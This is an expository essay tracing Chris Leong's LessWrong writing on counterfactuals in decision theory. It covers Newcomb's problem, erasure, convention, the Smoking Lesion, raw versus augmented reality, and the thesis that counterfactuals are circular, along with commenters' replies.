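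This gives the causal theorist an answer to Leong. Each counterfactual claim can be true separately, and a contradiction appears only if we require one complete world in which all of them hold. Leong requires this, arguing that an inconsistent world could not have existed. How well the answer works in Newcomb's problem depends on what "perfect" means. If the predictor is never wrong but could have been, every combination of choice and prediction is possible, so a single model can contain both variables, and CDT still recommends taking two boxes. If error is strictly impossible, Gallow's test does not allow the choice and the prediction in the same model, and we cannot use the theory to work out what two-boxing would have earned.

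Gallow concedes a similar gap, in that it is unclear what a person should do when offered a bet on the combined statement that there are no miracles and the initial conditions are unchanged. Schwarz raises this as one of eleven doubts in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* (2023), asking how it can be unclear whether to accept a bet that amounts to both parts if you should accept a bet on each. Gallow replied with the example of a coin that you flip only if you bet. It may be rational to bet that the coin won't land heads, or to bet that it won't land tails, but not to bet that it will land neither heads nor tails.

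Schwarz also argued that two correct models of parts of the world should fit together into a larger one. This doubt comes closer to Leong's complaint. Gallow replied that combining them would need models that allow overlapping variables, and called developing such models a worthwhile research project. Schwarz answered that developing them would undo the proposal. If a model contained the choice, the laws and the initial conditions, changing the choice would require a miracle, different initial conditions, or an impossible world. So Gallow's account avoids Leong's charge only as long as no model includes all three.

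### Relaxing an assumption instead of erasing it

Some readers accepted raw counterfactuals but not erasure. In October 2019 the LessWrong user reavowed, who wrote *Decisions with Non-Logical Counterfactuals*, wanted a decision theory based on consistent alternatives but saw no need for an agent to forget that it had seen the full box, since it could instead consider that it might be inside the predictor's simulation.

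Leong adopted a similar idea on 28 November 2019 in *Transparent Newcomb's Problem and the limitations of the Erasure framing*. Having to forget what you saw in the box had always felt "kind of shaky" to Leong, but we have to give up at least one of the problem's assumptions to compare one-boxing with two-boxing. Leong replaced "you see a full box" with "you see a full box, or the predictor simulates you seeing one". We already knew that the predictor simulates you, so the new statement rules out nothing and has the same effect as deleting the old one. But Leong thought it was easier to defend as a version of the same problem, and saw what counts as the same problem as a matter of social convention.

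The wording is loose, as Leong acknowledged. In January Leong had pointed out that a predictor might rely on high-level reasoning without running a full simulation.

With the assumption relaxed, an agent may find the box empty. It can then take one box or two, because the predictor considers only what the agent would do on seeing the box full. A policy specifies a choice for each case, so there are four policies. The payoffs below are worked out from the rules of the problem and do not come from Leong's post.

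| If the box is full | If the box is empty | What the agent finds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take one | Take two | Full box | $1,000,000 |
| Take two | Take one | Empty box | $0 |
| Take two | Take two | Empty box | $1,000 |

The third policy is a counterexample to Leong's claim in the January post that the reward depends only on whether an agent ultimately takes one box or two. An agent with this policy ultimately takes one box and gets nothing. Whether an agent gets the million depends on how it would respond to a full box, even if no full box ever appears.

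One commenter didn't see why two-boxing had ever seemed inconsistent, since the predictor can simulate a two-boxer, show the simulation a full box and see what happens. The commenter wrote a short Haskell program to demonstrate that two-boxing is a consistent outcome, and asked which part Leong disputed. Leong didn't dispute the program, but argued that the commenter needed to justify using it to represent the problem, just as a valid proof still needs true premises. The problem is normally stated with you seeing a full box, and without any mention of a simulation of you. Leong agreed with reading it the commenter's way but wanted a reason for doing so. The commenter then said they didn't disagree, since Leong was trying to justify what people already did.

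Whether this reading needs a justification depends on whether a simulation of you is you. If it is, a two-boxer in the simulation sees a full box, and the original wording already allows for two-boxers. Leong said we can't assume that it is, because a simulation only has to make the same decisions as you to predict you. It could even be an irrational agent with the opposite goals whose mistakes happen to produce your choices.

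Another commenter answered that there is no sharp boundary between you and your simulations, so a decision theory can't have separate rules for each. Someone could replace your neurons with tiny machines one at a time, move the result into software, and gradually stop running the software and prove theorems about it instead. Leong compared the case to selling a CD with a forged Michael Jackson autograph that matches the real signature atom for atom. The seller has still lied, and an observer outside the universe could see who signed it. But Leong was open to the idea that some simulations are you, and objected mainly to assuming that all of them are. Even this limited objection shows that the relaxed wording needs a defence.

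Leong still described the revision as a change to the erasure approach, and now asked which assumption to "erase or relax". By 25 March 2021 Leong had abandoned erasure. *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation* describes the January 2019 post as somewhat outdated because it defended an erasure model "that I no longer endorse", but still recommends changing the past to make a counterfactual consistent. Leong had therefore kept the preference for consistent alternatives that had led to the erasure model.

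## Late 2019 to 2022: convention, two views of reality and circularity

### Counterfactuals as convention

When Leong relaxed the statement that you see a full box, he appealed to social convention to justify treating the revised problem as the same problem. Two days later, on 30 November 2019, Leong developed this idea in *Counterfactuals as a matter of Social Convention*. A statement in a decision problem may describe only the actual world or every world we are supposed to compare, and the wording often doesn't make clear which.

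"The first box always contains $1000" suggests that the money is there whatever you choose, while "the first box contains $1000" may be only about what is actually in the box. Leong finds the same contrast between "Omega is a perfect predictor" and hearing from an infallible source that Omega will predict your choice correctly. A perfect predictor would presumably have been right whatever you chose, but the infallible source could be telling the truth even if Omega would have been wrong had you chosen differently.

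In Transparent Newcomb's problem, these readings determine which choice is better, though Leong does not work out the payoffs. If the million is in the box in every world we compare, but Omega is guaranteed to be right only in the actual world, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and is better. If Omega is right in every world and the box is full only in the actual one, two-boxing yields $1,000 and one-boxing is better. If the box is full and Omega is right in every world, no world contains a two-boxer and the problem is trivial.

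Leong thought this could count against erasure. Perhaps the problem already implies which statements apply everywhere, so we don't need to erase anything. Or perhaps the problem is ambiguous about this, and we should clear up the ambiguity instead of looking for something to erase.

One commenter replied that the paired phrasings mean the same thing, that there is only one world, and that what "could have been" exists only in our minds. Leong largely shared this intuition but thought we could still construct a meaningful, though not unique, notion of counterfactuals in our models of the world.

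Leong raised a harder objection in the post itself: counterfactuals determine which decisions are good, and surely that is not just a matter of convention. Leong expected to answer this in a later post and gave only a hint, linking to a comment by Abram Demski about probabilities being somewhere between subjective and objective.

### The Smoking Lesion

Leong gave part of an answer on 8 December 2019, in a LessWrong post comparing Newcomb's problem with the Smoking Lesion. In the Smoking Lesion, a lesion causes people to smoke and to get cancer, but smoking is harmless. In Leong's version, everyone with the lesion smokes and gets cancer, and nobody else does either. The lesion is outside the core of the brain and affects it through hormones.

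The two problems look alike. In both, the act comes with a small gain and a big loss. Smokers get the cigarette and the cancer, while two-boxers get the $1,000 and miss out on the million. Both problems also have a common cause behind the act and the loss. The lesion causes smoking and cancer, and the agent's brain causes the decision and the prediction.

Yet people usually treat the two differently. When we imagine a one-boxer taking both boxes, we may give them a two-boxer's brain, so that Omega predicts two-boxing and leaves the box empty. When we imagine a non-smoker smoking, we keep the link from brain to decision but cut the link from lesion to brain, so they don't get the lesion and stay healthy.

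Leong's explanation has a physical part and a conventional part. A brain and its decision are so tightly coupled that it is hard to imagine a mismatch without contradiction. We could add a chip that overrides the brain's output, but then we would hardly be discussing the same problem. The lesion is much easier to separate from the brain, since we only have to imagine that the hormones never arrive. This contradicts the problem statement but is physically consistent.

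We still need a reason to accept the result as the Smoking Lesion problem, and convention provides one. Leong suggests that some objects in a problem have a purpose. The brain's purpose is to make decisions and the predictor's is to predict them, so a version in which either fails to do this seems broken. The lesion has two purposes, to influence behaviour and to cause cancer, so the problem still seems intact if the lesion only causes cancer.

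The physical part of this explanation is more convincing than the conventional part. Omega also does two things, predicting the choice and filling the box, and it could still fill the box if it predicted badly. By Leong's test, the problem with a bad predictor should seem intact too. Physics doesn't stop us from cutting the link between brain and prediction either, since Omega could misread the brain. We keep that link because we want to discuss a perfect predictor, and a causal theorist could ask why this should tell us what to choose.

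Another commenter accepted that convention plays a part but thought of counterfactuals mainly as tools for a planning agent. Leong admitted that the two views are in tension and did not know how to resolve this completely. The strength of the physical links matters as well as convention, and Leong suspected that many properties make a counterfactual more or less acceptable. We would then use conventions to decide which properties an ambiguous problem has and which ones we require. Leong compared this to Scott Alexander's account of judging art, in which "better" sums up hundreds or thousands of objective questions with different weights.

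The same commenter thought the Smoking Lesion was really about people who can't fully trust their own minds. In the commenter's view, asking what FDT would do "with the lesion" is confused, because an agent with a disposition to smoke is not simply following FDT. Leong replied that the aim, at least for now, was to understand counterfactuals for agents without such defects.

By August 2022 Leong had largely accepted the objection about good decisions, writing that convention seemed useful for describing how people construct counterfactuals but not for determining how they should.

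### Raw and augmented reality

On 25 March 2021, in *Why 1-boxing doesn’t imply backwards causation*, Leong returned to the example of a student with a test on Friday. The student reasons that in a deterministic universe the result has been fixed since the start of time, so there is no point in studying.

Leong replies that we can look at the universe in two ways. Raw reality is the universe as it is, where the result is fixed, but so is the student's decision, and the result is fixed partly because the decision is. Augmented reality is the universe together with the counterfactuals we construct, and the student has a choice only in this view. The student goes wrong by combining a fixed result from raw reality with an open choice from augmented reality.

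In a comment under the post, Leong illustrated the difference with two functions that return sets of possible worlds:

| Function | Student | Transparent Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|
| `possible_world_pure()` | Either {study and pass} or {beach and fail}, but we don't know which | {one-box and get $1 million} |
| `possible_world_augmented()` | {study and pass, beach and fail} | {one-box and get $1 million, two-box and get $1,000} |

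An agent that chooses the best world in a set has to use the augmented set, because the pure set has only one member. The functions also show where the student's argument fails. Studying would make no difference if "pass" were the only outcome in the augmented set, but that doesn't follow from "pass" being the only outcome in the pure set.

Leong pointed out in the comments that raw reality differs from a raw counterfactual. Raw reality contains only what actually happens, while a raw counterfactual is an alternative world that we construct, so it belongs to augmented reality.

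One reader asked why we need the augmented view, since we could work out what kind of student passes the test, or what kind of agent ends up with the million, without mentioning choices. Leong answered that we need to be able to say both that our actions are fixed and that we can add counterfactuals to the world. Leong also noted that once we consider several possible raw realities, we have already introduced counterfactuals, since only one of them is true. This second point answers the reader better, because comparing kinds of students requires more than one kind, and raw reality contains only the actual student.

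The reader then suggested attaching a probability to each world in the augmented set, which would give one-boxing a probability of 1 and two-boxing a probability of 0 in the transparent problem. But these probabilities don't help us choose, because we can rank the two worlds by their payoffs and would rank them the same way if the probabilities were reversed.

### Changing the past without backwards causation

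Leong argues that one-boxing doesn't require a choice made now to cause an earlier prediction. Since we construct counterfactuals, they don't need to have the same past as the actual world. A decision counterfactual changes the act but keeps the actual past, which makes the two inconsistent, so Leong changes the past as well.

We construct the counterfactual by working backwards. We start with two-boxing, infer that the agent must have had a two-boxer's brain, and conclude that Omega predicted this and left the box empty. But within the counterfactual, events happen in the usual order. The agent's earlier state leads to Omega's prediction, Omega leaves the box empty, and the agent later takes both boxes.

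Some philosophers hold that causation just is a relation between counterfactuals. They could object that Leong's account implies backwards causation, since on his account the prediction would have been different if the choice had been. Leong answers that a difference between two pasts isn't enough for backwards causation. If we defined backwards causation so that it was enough, we could concede that it exists and ask why it matters.

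For the same reason, Leong thinks it is misleading to say "if I made a different choice, then the past would be different". In raw reality, you can only make the choice you actually make. In augmented reality, the claim means that a version of you who would have chosen differently is in a counterfactual with a different past.

This argument removes an objection to one-boxing, but it does not show that counterfactuals with different pasts are the right ones to use. Leong acknowledged this in August 2022, writing that refuting the charge of backwards causation no longer seemed enough to show that we should one-box.

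### Can we explain counterfactuals without using them?

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals* (5 June 2021), Leong asked why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals. Someone deciding whether to publish a post could expect the world to explode if they did, or fill in the future at random. The obvious answer is that such an agent would make bad decisions.

But to say this, we have to imagine how agents with different counterfactuals would do in various possible worlds, so we need to know which worlds are possible. We would reject a set containing only our own world and one with unicorns and fountains of gold, because we expect an agent that relied on it to do badly. But that expectation also depends on which worlds we count as possible. An agent that counts a set of worlds W as possible will judge other agents by how well they do in W, so it will usually conclude that agents who use W decide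 well and that agents who use another set do worse.

Leong concludes that we can understand counterfactuals only from within counterfactual reasoning. Following an essay by Yudkowsky, Leong thinks circular justification can be acceptable, particularly if the alternative is to stop at a claim with no justification. Physicists imagine frictionless balls and mathematicians suppose things that may be false, so it makes sense to treat counterfactuals, or something very like them, as a basic concept.

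Leong compares this view to Immanuel Kant's claim that the mind imposes certain basic concepts on experience. Kant thought we know about space and time independently of experience, but the evidence for Einstein's theory of relativity changed how physicists understood them. Leong's starting concepts can be revised in light of evidence.

The argument does not determine which counterfactuals to use. A one-boxer and a two-boxer can each imagine the worlds they consider possible and find that their own theory does best. Leong linked to a similar suggestion by Caspar Oesterheld that there may be no neutral measure for comparing decision theories. After writing the post, Leong felt certain of understanding counterfactuals much better but did not know how to turn this into a concrete theory.

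### The prize and the replies

On 1 January 2022 Leong offered $1,000 for the best post engaging with the idea that counterfactuals are circular. In the announcement, Leong considered the objection that needing counterfactuals to justify counterfactuals is different from needing them to understand counterfactuals. Leong replied that we could follow rules for manipulating symbols without the concept of counterfactuals, but we wouldn't understand what we were doing. Even a rule such as "if given this string, do that" seems to rely on the concept.

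The LessWrong user tailcalled won with *Some thoughts on “The Nature of Counterfactuals”*, which argues that people invented counterfactuals but not causality. The laws of physics work almost equally well in either direction of time, so they don't show by themselves that the past produces the future. The evidence comes from entropy, roughly a measure of disorder. Our universe began with low entropy, which has risen since. Very few possible final states lead back to such a beginning, and very few histories that obey the laws show such a steady rise. tailcalled concludes that the universe probably started in a low-entropy state and developed forwards. On this view, counterfactuals are altered versions of the real causal process, and we invent them because they are useful.

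Evolution explains why we reason causally. It produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and those that reason this way leave more descendants. We can state this as a fact about which organisms became common, without asking what would have happened otherwise. But tailcalled found the causal explanation more enlightening than the description alone, and admitted that "perhaps here Chris_Leong's circularity sneaks back a bit".

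tailcalled also sketched a proof that someone choosing a program for an AI should choose one that acts like a follower of CDT. The proof assumes that the program affects the world only through its outputs. If the code is public, for example, others can read it and predict what the AI will do, and CDT can fail. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the problems that led Leong to ask about counterfactuals. Leong, who already thought that evolution had shaped our use of counterfactuals, had warned tailcalled not to assume that this rules out circularity.

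Other commenters were less sympathetic. Zack_M_Davis thought that causal models, which we can learn from observations, had already solved the problem. Leong replied that these models don't solve Newcomb's problem and may not avoid circularity either. Suppose a variable records that a light switch is on. Without counterfactuals, we can say that the switch is on now and off at another time, but not that it could have been off now.

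Steven Byrnes argued that counterfactual reasoning is a set of operations on the brain's model of the world. When people disagree about Newcomb's problem, he thought, they perform the same kind of operation on different beliefs about free will and about Omega. He concluded that which counterfactuals we should use in making decisions is a question for decision theory, and he doubted that Leong's study of the nature of counterfactuals in general would help answer it. Leong agreed that there is no single correct notion of a counterfactual, but saw no need to cleanly separate reasoning well about counterfactuals from reasoning well in general. Byrnes's doubt is reasonable, since Leong's circularity argument had not yet helped to choose between decision theories.

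### An ontological shift

Leong applied the circularity thesis in *Getting Unstuck on Counterfactuals*, posted on 20 July 2022. In an earlier post, Stephen Casper had imagined an agent outside the universe that uses CDT to choose the source code of an agent inside it, and concludes that the inner agent should use FDT. This looks self-defeating, because we seem to be using CDT to reject CDT. Leong saw it as part of a process of reflective equilibrium, in which we revise our principles and judgements in the light of each other until they fit together. We have to start reasoning from somewhere, even if we later reject the starting point.

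In August, Leong described the move from ordinary thinking about choice to determinism as an "ontological shift", a change in what we take to exist. Real alternatives don't exist in a deterministic world, so we have to find something in that world that plays roughly the same role, and there may be no neat way to do this.

Newcomb's problem shows why the replacement is difficult. We want the options to share a past so that we can compare them fairly, but we also want each one to fit the laws of physics and Omega's prediction, and we can't have both. Leong now hoped that studying how evolution gave us these incompatible demands would help us decide how to combine them.

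In the December post *Decisions: Ontologically Shifting to Determinism*, Leong chose consistency. Once we change some of the past to match the decision, we lose the main advantage of a fixed past, that it makes the comparison look fair. Leong saw no obvious way to change only selected parts, so preferred to carry all the consequences backwards until someone finds a better theory.

We then imagine an agent outside all these universes who chooses the one with the highest utility. Omega predicts only the agent inside the universe, so we can treat the outside agent as having free will in the ordinary sense, and its choice doesn't raise the same problem again. In Transparent Newcomb's problem, the outside agent compares a universe where you take one box and get $1 million with one where you take both and get $1,000. The box is empty in the second universe, which is consistent with the statement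 that you see a million if that statement describes only the actual world. Leong refers here to the 2019 post on convention, which suggested that a problem's wording often contains such information.

Leong acknowledged that this closely resembles timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT, and hoped to clarify what that approach involves. In the post, Leong set aside how to construct the universes in general and assumed that comparing them is fair. Whether the comparison is fair was half of the difficulty Leong had described in August, so the outside agent does not resolve that difficulty.

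In February 2023 a commenter on the 2021 circularity post compared counterfactuals to the word "chair". The commenter argued that we share a rough understanding of what it would mean for Lee Harvey Oswald not to have shot Kennedy, which helps us communicate but doesn't tell us how to make decisions. Leong agreed with most of this but thought the different kinds of counterfactual probably grew out of the same intuitions. Leong also conceded that people often aren't trying to construct a consistent counterfactual, and that more thought was needed about when consistency matters.
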